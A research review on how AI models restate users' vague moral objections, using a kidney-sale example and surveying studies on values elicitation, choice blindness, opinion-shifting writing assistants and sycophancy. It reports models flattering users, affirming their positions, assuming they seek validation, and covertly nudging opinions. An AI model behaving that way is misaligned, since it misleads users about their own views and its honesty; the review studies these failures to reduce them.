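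*Knowing but Not Showing* found that models tend to recognize ambiguity without asking about it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues took complete instructions for tasks such as coding and math and had a simulated user reveal them a piece at a time. Average performance fell by 39 percent compared with giving the models everything at once, partly because the models attempted an answer too early and then relied on it too heavily. If moral conversations go the same way, an assistant that decides in its first reply that the user's objection is about exploitation may treat the user's later story about an uncle's gift as a side issue.

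### Asking people whether the wording fits

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the largest of these tests of restating and checking individual moral views in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, collects values that could guide an AI system. They asked 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, what ChatGPT should consider when answering a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked each participant what they paid attention to in similar choices of their own. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to, and the participant could ask for changes.

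About 97 percent of participants ended up with a card, and 89 percent felt well represented by the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. So GPT-4 could word most people's values in a way they accepted, even on a subject as divisive as abortion, when it could ask several rounds of questions. It would have less to work with from the kidney user, who has typed only one sentence.

Some participants approved a card that the chatbot had effectively written for somebody else. Before showing a new card, the software looked for an existing one that seemed to express the same value and, if it found one, showed that instead. In a later check, 95 percent of participants said the merged card represented them well. This could be because many people share the same few values or because people accept any card that comes close, and the approval rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The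 next section covers whether people notice a wrong restatement.

Klingefjord and colleagues also publish a complete interview, which is more revealing than the averages. The participant, a Christian woman, first said that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby has a soul and that abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked about her own life, and she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. Eventually it offered her a card called "Religious Adherence," with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs.

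She replied "Yes exactly," but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot explained that it would respect each user's beliefs, and asked whether she was now satisfied with the card. She said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview.

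The card replaced a claim about what is true with a preference about how software should treat its users. It omitted her actual grounds, which were the soul and the charge of murder. The chatbot checked its restatement with her, but when she corrected it, it narrowed the question until she could say yes.

Klingefjord and colleagues regard the softening as a success. They define a value as something a person attends to when choosing and cares about for its own sake, and they designed the interview to get past slogans and rules. They note with approval that participants later ranked another religious card, "Faith-anchored personal growth," above hers. Their approach is a reasonable way to look for values that Americans with different politics can share, but a poor way to find out what one person thinks is wrong with abortion or with selling a kidney.

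One interview can't show how often this happens. Across the whole sample, Klingefjord and colleagues found no correlation between how ideological a participant's first message was and how well the participant felt the process captured what they cared about. This is some evidence that people with strong religious or political views didn't feel less well served. However, a language model rated how ideological the messages were, and the survey question didn't ask participants to compare the card with their first message.

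*AI and My Values* (2026) describes a newer approach in which an AI infers people's values from their casual chats with it and then shows them the result. The researchers also gave participants a standard values questionnaire so that they wouldn't have to rely only on participants' approval. In interviews, they asked people to explain reactions such as "I would never say it that way, but that is exactly what I believe." A restatement can be faithful even if it sounds nothing like the user. By contrast, the card in the abortion interview sounded religious but left out the woman's religious claim.

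### Minority grounds and flattened wording

The Habermas Machine restates the views of a group. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. The members then write criticisms of it, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

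Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the system, the simulated election contributed most to this success. An assistant could similarly draft several restatements of the kidney objection and choose the one it expects the user to accept. But people can accept a statement that leaves out their reasons. For example, the whole group would probably accept "Any policy on kidney donation must protect the vulnerable", although it doesn't explain why a given member opposes payment.

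Statements revised in response to the members' criticism won more approval than the originals, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time people had put in. The original statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportional weight, while the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. This is good evidence for letting people correct a restatement, and it suggests that a model can preserve unusual views.

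Models seem to do worse when they summarize a large number of opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that model-written summaries systematically underrepresent minority perspectives and vary with the order of the input. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared how well summaries of 1,000 opinions covered people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' and how well they covered everyone else. This is a sensible test for opinions about tariffs, one of the paper's two topics, but it would miss some users who ask about kidney sales. Opposition to kidney sales is common, so someone who opposes them on religious grounds may agree with the majority but for a reason few of them share.

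A request for fairness can also contain several distinct objections. The essay on the Habermas Machine describes the dispute over how the United States allocated kidneys for transplant in the early 2000s. Critics asked whether the system treated old people and different demographic groups fairly, and whether it took account of medical urgency. After public consultation, officials adopted a formula with ten variables, in a process that took 20 years. If someone had summarized the complaints at the start as "the system is unfair," every critic might have agreed, but the summary would not have helped anyone fix the system.

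The same essay warns that a model may misread people who struggle to put their views into words, or who write most naturally in another language or in nonstandard English. Users who write fluently need restatements least, but they tend to get the most accurate ones because their writing gives the assistant more evidence about what they mean.

Help with wording can also shift a person's writing toward the model's usual style. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about cultural topics, some with suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans' and removed some of its cultural detail. The study concerned style more than moral opinion. Still, if a user appeals to family honor or the sanctity of the body, an assistant may restate the objection in terms of autonomy and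 consent, which changes the reasons behind it.

This evidence supports a limited worry that assistants will misstate religious, traditional and minority objections. Models can probably describe such views well when someone names them, since their training data includes a great deal of theology. The risk is greater when the user hasn't given a reason for the objection and the assistant has to choose one, because it may choose the one that the largest number of people would accept.

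### When rewording changes the answer

Even an accurate restatement could do harm if the model answers the new wording differently. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much wording affects models' moral verdicts. They collected 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts in 11 ways, and four other models, from early 2025 or before, judged the originals and the rewrites. The researchers also used a smaller sample to test different ways of asking for the verdict.

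| What changed | Verdicts that differed from the original |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same model judged the post again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The model could reply freely, without verdict labels | 55.0% |

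Trivial edits to a post changed the models' verdicts no more than asking about the same post twice did. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, especially when the rewritten post used the third person and called its writer "the main person." In that version, the models also explained their verdicts in more confident language. Changes in the instructions and layout still altered about 19 percent of reasoning models' verdicts.

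In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question, about whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now blamed him, and one called him paternalistic. The facts were the same, but he sounded more sure of himself. An assistant that restates "it's just not right" as "you're certain that payment is always wrong" makes a similar change, and might then answer the user more harshly than the original sentence deserved.

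Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the main conflict. Even so, van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly alter who seems responsible or what they seem to have intended, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable. The posts also concern blame in private quarrels, while the user asking about kidney sales objects to a practice. The finding that about a quarter of verdicts changed with the wording may therefore not apply to answers about kidney sales, particularly from newer models.

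The result for free replies may matter more for an assistant than the one for point of view. The models blamed the writer in 38 percent of cases when they had to choose a label, but in only 9 percent when they could answer freely. Their free replies often gave support and practical advice instead of a verdict. The comparison is rough because another model classified these replies. A steelman is similar to the forced label because it turns the kidney user's remark into a thesis for the assistant to judge, so a user who wanted to talk through their unease may get a ruling on an argument instead.

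A steelman also adds premises, and a different argument should often get a different answer. If the assistant adds the premise that lenders will press poor people to sell, its answer should discuss lenders. If the user then rejects that premise, the assistant should go back to the user's own sentence and answer again. Correcting only the restatement would leave the user with an answer to an objection they didn't make.

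## How a restatement affects the person who hears it

Restating an objection aloud is safer than restating it silently only if the user can tell when the assistant has got it wrong. People are worse at this than most would expect. They will sometimes defend a moral opinion opposite to the one they gave a few minutes earlier.

### Defending the opposite opinion

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park in Sweden and gave each a survey on a clipboard. About half rated 12 general moral principles. The others rated 12 statements about current controversies, such as whether it is morally defensible to buy sex where prostitution is legal and regulated. The scale ran from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Participants then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them.

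By then, a lightly glued slip carrying some of the statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to strongly agree that they should. The trick reversed two of the three answers each person read out.

Participants noticed the reversal immediately in about 41 percent of cases, usually saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. They claimed afterward to have noticed a few more. But 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original opinions judged that 53 percent had argued unequivocally for the opposite view at least once. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a reversal "choice blindness."

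People noticed reversals more often when their rating was extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of them when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral convictions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

After a participant read a statement aloud, the experimenter summed it up as a question, "so you do agree that...?", to make sure the person understood what the rating implied. Many people confirmed a summary of an opinion they had just rejected. So when an assistant restates a user's objection and asks "Is that it?", the user's "yes" is weaker evidence than it looks.

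Some differences between an assistant's restatement and the trick favor the user. The survey page looked like the participant's own record, so anyone who doubted it had to assume they had misremembered their answer or marked it wrongly. The kidney user's sentence stays on the screen, and the restatement below it plainly comes from the assistant. People often keep their own answer when they know that a different one comes from a machine. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw an AI system's answer. When it differed from theirs, they switched about 33 percent of the time. Judging faces is very different from judging organ sales, but the result suggests that being open about the source of a restatement helps.

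Other differences make it harder for the user to notice a change. The survey trick reversed people's verdicts, whereas an assistant that restates the kidney objection as a worry about exploitation keeps the verdict and changes only the reason for it. A user who is skimming may see that the assistant has their verdict right and read no further. The user also never wrote down a reason, so they have nothing to compare the restatement with.

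People are especially bad at keeping track of text they didn't write. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their selection. Participants failed to report the swap in 91 percent of 200 cases. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

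Accepting a false account of one's opinion can change the opinion. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people sometimes come to like a rejected option more after it is presented to them as their choice. Wu cites work in which secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, including Hall and Johansson, reported two experiments on political issues, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers, and a week later their opinions were still closer to those answers than at the start. The shift was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for the altered answer.

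That last finding applies to a conversation about selling kidneys. Suppose a user thinks body parts should not be for sale, and the assistant restates this as an objection to exploitation. If the user doesn't correct the restatement and the assistant asks why exploitation is wrong, the user can probably give good reasons. By the end, they may have a different objection from the one they started with and sincerely believe it was theirs all along.

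### Opinions that follow the wording

An AI's wording can influence people even when it doesn't deceive them about what they said before. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others used a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Participants whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and the effect in the other direction was equally large.

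The participants' own opinions also shifted, though less. In a later survey, 45 percent of those whose assistant favored social media said it is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence. People wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5 percent whole, and the posts of those who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned toward the assistant's view. Few participants noticed the slant, with 30 percent of those who disagreed with the assistant saying its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10 percent of those who agreed.

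Several of the same researchers worked on *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026), a study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci that comprised two experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, on standardized testing, opinions shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. People who read the same arguments as a fixed list before writing shifted less.

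In the second experiment, people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, except in the control group. Warning people about the bias before they wrote made no difference, nor did telling them immediately afterward.

These assistants pushed a fixed position, sometimes against the user's own view, whereas a restatement is supposed to take the user's side. A restatement is more likely to change the user's grounds for objecting, which neither team measured. The comparison with the fixed list suggests that reading a restatement influences people less than building on it. Editing the assistant's wording and continuing from there is closer to co-writing, so inviting users to revise a restatement may increase its influence on them as well as its accuracy.

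*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to an assistant's restatement, because the AI in them tried to express the user's own opinion. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with each of three political propositions from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their view. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then used either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write a new paragraph for them, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion.

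Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23 percent of the time, mostly in small ways. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet about 10,000 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, formed a different impression of the writers from the AI versions than from the writers' own paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers how acceptable they would find each kind of change.

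| How AI-assisted paragraphs came across to readers | Change, in points out of 100 | How acceptable writers found such a change, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also came across as more confident and optimistic, and as less angry and disgusted. That last change would matter to a user whose objection to kidney sales is mainly disgust, since a fluent restatement could remove the feeling they were trying to express.

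The changes were largest when the model had only the numerical rating or the list of reasons, averaging more than 10 points across the scales. They fell to about 5 or 6 points when it had the person's full paragraph. The kidney user has typed a single sentence, which is much closer to the first case. This is good evidence for asking users to say more before restating their objection.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to reduce the distortion. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they preferred. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position produced no significant improvement either. They succeeded by having the model write several versions and using trained scoring models to select the one expected to distort the position least. This cut the added extremity by about 55 percent, but writers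 then preferred the AI version in only 49 percent of cases, down from 59. The more faithful text had also lost some of the clarity and confidence that writers had liked.

### Feeling understood and being understood

Several experiments have found that people respond well to a listener who restates what they say, but "respond well" covers different outcomes, and one can occur without the others. A person may like the listener without feeling understood, or feel understood by someone who has misunderstood them. They may also be understood perfectly and keep the same opinion.

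In a 2010 study by Harry Weger and colleagues, interviewers talked with 180 students and either paraphrased their answers or gave simple acknowledgments. The students liked the paraphrasing interviewers more, but they felt no better understood and were no more satisfied with the conversation. A later experiment by Weger's group, with 115 participants, compared acknowledgments and advice with a fuller kind of active listening, in which the listener paraphrased, asked questions and showed involvement. People felt better understood by the active listeners. Paraphrasing alone may therefore do less than its reputation in counseling suggests, and the questions may matter more.

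People can also feel heard by a machine. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had participants describe a difficult situation, then gave them a reply written by either an AI system or a person, sometimes with a false label of its source. The AI's replies made participants feel more heard than the human replies did, but the effect was weaker when participants believed that an AI had written them. An assistant's users know they are talking to an AI, so they probably get the smaller benefit. The AI was also better than people at identifying the emotions in what participants wrote. This is some evidence of actual understanding, but identifying sadness is easier than identifying why somebody objects to kidney sales.

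Asking users whether they feel understood cannot establish that a restatement is accurate. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, many writers said the AI paragraph captured their opinion better than their own had, although it made them look more extreme than they wanted to. For the same reason, the high approval rates for the values cards described earlier don't establish that the cards were accurate.

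Being heard doesn't reliably change people's minds either. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had pairs of Americans who disagreed about gun control chat online. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested more considerate versions of one person's messages before they sent them, for example by restating the partner's point first. People accepted about two thirds of these suggestions. Their partners rated the conversations as better and became more respectful of the other side, but opinions about guns didn't change. Erik Santoro and colleagues (2025) tested listening in video conversations about immigration with about 1,500 Americans. Good listening made people think better of the person trying to persuade them, but it didn't make that person more persuasive.

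The results thus only partly support Dennett's claim that a fair restatement wins a receptive audience. The audience may like the critic more without being more open to the criticism. This is mostly good for an assistant that doesn't want to convert anyone, since it can be courteous about the kidney objection without gaining unearned influence over the user. The results also weaken any argument for restatement that depends on its power to persuade.

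### Confidence in a weak objection

A steelman might leave users too sure of a bad argument. An assistant can write a fluent case for almost any objection, but users who see their half-formed thought written up clearly could easily conclude that it had merit.

Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers who had seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs seem 18 points more confident, while writers who had already seemed confident gained less than 3 points. Other readers shifted their opinions more after reading AI-assisted paragraphs than after reading unassisted ones. The difference was about 3 points out of 100 where AI help had changed readers' impressions of the writer most, and it disappeared where AI help had changed them little.

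These measurements cover how other people see writers and react to them, but not the writers' own confidence. However, a user whose objection is restated is also a reader of the restatement, and would find it persuasive when it supports what they already think, unless they were unusually detached.

Research on sycophancy provides more direct evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people who talked with agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. The paper treats this as a problem of biased sampling. If an assistant selects arguments because they fit what the user has said, the user hears what seem to be independent reasons, but would have heard similar ones for the opposite view had they expressed it. A user who doesn't allow for this will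 become more confident without learning anything about kidney sales.

An assistant that improves an objection and then praises it can therefore make the user overconfident. But the steelman policy also includes a reply to the objection. A user who reads a strong version of their objection followed by a strong reply might end up less confident than they should be, particularly if the reply addresses the wrong ground. The user is probably influenced more by whichever of the two they think is right about them. An experiment to settle this would have to record users' confidence before and after the conversation. The user study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) does this for discussions with more and less sycophantic assistants, and it also measures opinion, trust, respect and satisfaction separately.

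Asking people to explain a mechanism may reduce overconfidence. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people lowered their estimates of how well they understood a policy they supported after trying to explain step by step how it would work. Their opinions also seemed to become more moderate, but researchers who later repeated the experiment confirmed only the drop in claimed understanding. In the kidney example, an assistant could ask the user how payment would put pressure on the poor. The question wouldn't suit a user who objects to the sale itself, because that objection has no mechanism to explain.

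### Flattery and the user's framing

Tests of sycophancy usually check whether a model gives up a correct answer to please someone. This works badly for moral claims, which rarely have an agreed answer. *ELEPHANT* (2025) therefore measures social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of users' desired self-image. Models offered emotional validation in 76 percent of cases, far more often than people did. On posts from Am I the Asshole where readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 42 percent of the time on average, ranging from 18 to 65 percent.

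The benchmark also tests whether a model accepts a user's framing of a problem, and a steelman can look rigorous while doing so. If a user who objects to kidney sales assumes that patients would bid against each other, a steelman built on that assumption leaves it unexamined. Another test uses pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides, and checks whether a model tells both people that they are in the right. Similarly, if one user objects to kidney sales and another objects to the ban on them, an assistant may reasonably give each the best case for their view, but it shouldn't tell both that they are right.

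*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applies these measures to the same models through their chat interfaces and through the interfaces programmers use, and reports different results. Most research uses the programmers' interfaces, so the figures it produces may not match what users see in chat.

Assistants seem to flatter users partly because they make mistaken assumptions about what users want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models state their assumptions about the people writing to them. On datasets of social questions, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation." The researchers then found patterns inside the models that corresponded to these assumptions and used them to increase or reduce sycophancy, which suggests that the assumptions help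 cause it. An assistant that assumes the kidney user wants reassurance will tend to choose a flattering restatement, when the user may have wanted to know whether their objection is sound.

The Transmitter describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 percent more often than people did. Participants trusted the sycophantic answers more and often called the models that gave these answers "objective" or "fair", which makes sycophancy harder to fix. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

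In *Values in the Wild*, published by Anthropic, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analyzed 308,210 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025, after removing those mainly about facts. Another copy of Claude classified each response, and no person read the conversations. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 percent of conversations, mildly supported them in 14.5 percent, reframed them in 6.6 percent and resisted them in 5.4 percent. Many conversations contained no clear values to respond to. Among the rest, Claude reframed the user's values in about 10 percent.

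Huang and colleagues use "reframing" to mean acknowledging a person's core concern while directing them toward another perspective. It was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships, where people expressed values such as honesty or self-improvement and Claude responded with values such as emotional validation. Reframing is broader than restating an objection, and a reply can offer another perspective without misdescribing the user's own, so the 6.6 percent does not measure how often substitution occurs. The classifier also recorded only values that users stated explicitly, so it would often have little to compare when a user made a vague claim like the kidney sentence. The models are now several generations old, but the same method could measure how often a current assistant reframes moral objections.

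### Turning the claim into a question

One simple kind of restatement makes models less sycophantic. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into 10 assertions that varied in certainty, whose view they expressed and whether the claim was positive or negative. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also scored the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

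Replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than replies to questions, which showed almost none. Sycophancy also rose with the certainty the user expressed, so "I am convinced that..." drew more of it than a plain statement. The researchers then had a model turn each assertion into a question before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when one model rewrote the message and a second model answered only the rewritten version.

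The kidney user's objection would become the question "Is it wrong to pay people for their kidneys?" This has a big advantage over a steelman, because it adds no reason for the objection and so can't attribute the wrong one to the user. But it leaves out that the user has already taken a position. Someone who has just declared a moral conviction may dislike a reply that treats it as an open question, and someone who is angry about a news story hasn't asked anything. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could subtly change what users intended and make replies less empathetic. They tested only single messages written by a model, and the topics didn't include organ sales or comparable moral controversies.

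The finding about certainty also fits poorly with the caffeinated-tea example from the Reddit experiments, where models became harsher once the writer sounded surer of himself. That example was a single post about the writer's own conduct, while Dubois and colleagues tested hundreds of messages, so their finding is the better guide to the general tendency. Both results are reasons for an assistant not to make a user sound more certain than they were.

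Other 2026 work suggests limits to the method. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that with short factual questions, nearly all of the user's influence on the model comes from the answer they mention rather than the stance they express around it. "Is it wrong to pay people for their kidneys?" still contains the user's answer, that it is wrong, though a moral verdict may work differently from a fact. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions, found that a model's tendency to follow users' opinions is distinct from its sensitivity to how a claim is framed. A model could therefore become less sensitive to framing and still defer too much to users.

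Cruder methods of reducing sycophancy can also make a model worse at accepting corrections, which it needs to do when it checks a restatement with the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers removed a tiny set of a model's weights that supported sycophancy. The model became less sycophantic, but it also responded less to corrections from reliable sources. An assistant that restates a moral objection has to accept "that isn't what I meant" immediately, since the user is the authority on what they meant, while keeping its own judgment about whether the objection succeeds.

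### Checks that could catch a wrong restatement

Experimenters have already tried the simplest safeguards. Warnings failed in both of the large studies that tested them, and people made few edits when invited to. In the Swedish survey, summing up an opinion as a yes-or-no question left about half of the reversals uncorrected. A better check has to ask the user for a response that is difficult to give just by agreeing.

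The assistant could offer two contrasting readings, such as worry about the sellers and objection to the sale itself. The user could then compare them, whereas participants in Wu's experiment never saw the two answers side by side after the swap. Offering both would also show the user that the assistant isn't sure what they meant. However, Wu didn't test whether showing both answers would have exposed the swap. The experiment on everyday decisions described earlier also suggests a drawback, because people who had answered an assistant's questions scrutinized its later advice less.

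Asking users to correct a restatement in their own words demands more of them than asking whether it is right. They can't answer "How would you put it?" with a yes, and their reply gives the assistant new evidence about the reason for their objection. Related methods have worked well. Written criticisms helped the Habermas Machine produce statements that won more approval. In medicine, a 2020 review by Jason Talevski and colleagues covered teach-back, in which patients explain a clinician's instructions in their own words, and found benefits in most of the studies it covered. However, teach-back checks whether the patient has understood the clinician, while an assistant needs to check its own understanding of the user.

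An assistant should ask what is wrong with its restatement before it asks the user to defend or develop it, because Strandberg's participants shifted most when they argued for an opinion that wasn't theirs. Better still, it could ask for the user's own account before offering any wording. Wu similarly proposes that people who rate AI answers state their criteria before choosing. Even one extra sentence from the kidney user, such as "my uncle would have been insulted," gives the user and the assistant something to check the restatement against.

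## How each behaviour could be trained

In a conversation about kidney sales, the user may never state their actual objection, so we can't tell from the transcript alone whether the assistant restated it correctly. Training therefore needs examples in which someone has written out the full objection and then hidden most of it from the assistant. Researchers have trained models with hidden user goals for factual questions, writing and coding. No published experiment seems to have done this for vague moral objections, so the data design, the three targets and the reward formula below are untested proposals.

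### Building data with a hidden claim

Training starts with a precise moral claim that includes its ground, scope and strength, and whether the person also wants a law. Real people are the best source of these claims. A model asked to invent objections to kidney sales would probably produce simple ones with a single ground each, whereas people hold two grounds at once or make an exception for a relative.

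A writer then turns the claim into a message this person might type on a phone, leaving out the ground and most other details. Several readers who see only the message try to guess the ground. If nearly all of them guess correctly, the message isn't vague.

The precise claim goes to a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, while the assistant gets only the message. The assistant replies, the simulator answers from the claim, and a judge that can read both the claim and the conversation scores the result. One complete record could look like this:

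| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Precise claim | Living people shouldn't sell a kidney, because parts of the body aren't things anyone may sell. |
| Ground | The sale itself. Poverty and unequal access play no part. |
| Scope | Cash, tax credits and anything else that works as a price. Covering a donor's travel and lost wages is fine. |
| Strength | Firm. Better terms wouldn't change it, though a very large number of lives might. |
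| Morality or law | Thinks selling is wrong, but has no settled view on a ban. |
| Background | An uncle gave a kidney to his sister and would have taken an offer of money as an insult. |
| Message the assistant sees | It's just not right to pay people for their kidneys. |
| Verdicts on test cases | A millionaire sells a kidney: wrong. Two families exchange kidneys: fine. The state pays for a dead donor's funeral: unsure. |
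| Restatement to accept | A kidney isn't something people should sell, whatever the price. |
| Restatements to correct | Buyers would exploit poor sellers. Payment would drive away unpaid donors. |
| Manner | Writes short messages, answers what the assistant asks and volunteers nothing else. |
| Kind of message | Vague, with a hidden ground. |

The judge can use the test cases as evidence in addition to the simulator's approval, since an assistant that has settled on exploitation as the user's objection will probably get the millionaire case wrong.

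The same message, such as the kidney sentence, should appear in many records where users mean different things by it, in roughly the proportions found among real users. Otherwise the assistant learns that the message always means one thing.

Some records should have no hidden ground. The simulator then has only the verdict and a few reactions to cases. When the assistant asks for a reason, the simulator should answer something like "I don't know, it just feels wrong," and it should reject every ground the assistant offers. Many people would accept a plausible one, but a simulator that did the same would reward the assistant for inventing reasons.

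In other records, the assistant doesn't need to restate the objection. One user may write that nobody should sell part of their body but that reimbursing expenses is fine, and ask for the best counterargument. Another may ask which countries allow payment, or type the kidney sentence in anger after reading about a crooked broker. The assistant should give an answer or a short acknowledgment, and should lose points if it guesses at the user's reasons.

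*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a similar design for ordinary requests. The researchers withhold parts of a complete specification, varying how much is missing and how many exchanges the assistant may use. They then test the trained assistants with people and measure the quality of the output and how burdensome the conversation is. A specification is easier to recover than the reason behind a moral objection, because people who want something made can usually recognize whether they got it.

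### What each policy should aim for

Training a model to steelman requires a reward for strong arguments. A judge can compare versions of the case against kidney sales and prefer the one that survives more objections, without knowing anything about the user. The user's hidden claim matters only when the reply attributes the argument to the user.

To train an assistant to answer the claim as stated, a judge compares its reply with the visible message and marks down every ground, exception or degree of certainty that the assistant added without labelling it as a condition. The judge would mark down the "always" in the literal reply from the first section. This policy is probably the easiest to train because the judge hardly needs the hidden claim.

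The target for training the assistant to check with the user should be that, by the end of the conversation, its account of the objection either matches the hidden claim or acknowledges that the user has no worked-out ground. Of the behaviours, this one depends most on a simulated user that can reply.

The training target also has to include the final reply, because an assistant could learn that the user objects to the sale itself and then recommend a high fixed price anyway. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in question answering over several turns. Its tests use a simulated user that has the correct clarification and replies "irrelevant" to any question that misses it, and the bottleneck is the answer the model gives after the clarification.

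### Supervised examples and preference pairs

Supervised training, the simplest method, pairs each message with a good reply and makes the model more likely to produce that reply. The person who writes the replies shouldn't see the hidden claim. A writer who knows that the user objects to the sale itself might write "I'm guessing you don't think a kidney should have a price." Such guesses are always right in the training data, so the model learns to guess confidently from a sentence that doesn't support the guess. With the invented figures from the first section, a model that guessed each ground as often as it appeared in the data would be right only about a third of the time.

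Direct preference optimization trains a model on preference pairs, each containing two replies to the same message, with one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, measured against the model's starting point. For the kidney record, a reply that offers exploitation as a guess should be marked as better than one that states it as the user's view. Ranking a clarifying question against a full answer is harder, because the question's value depends on the rest of the conversation.

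Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that ordinary preference data handles this comparison badly. Annotators usually see only the assistant's next message, and they may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much to a question that leaves the job unfinished. Zhang and colleagues judge a clarifying question by the later answers it permits:

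1. They take a question to which different people expect different answers, and create one simulated user for each answer.
2. Each simulated user replies to the model's clarifying question in line with the answer that user expects.
3. The model reads each reply and answers again.
4. The clarifying question scores the share of users who got the answer they expected. A direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies straight away.
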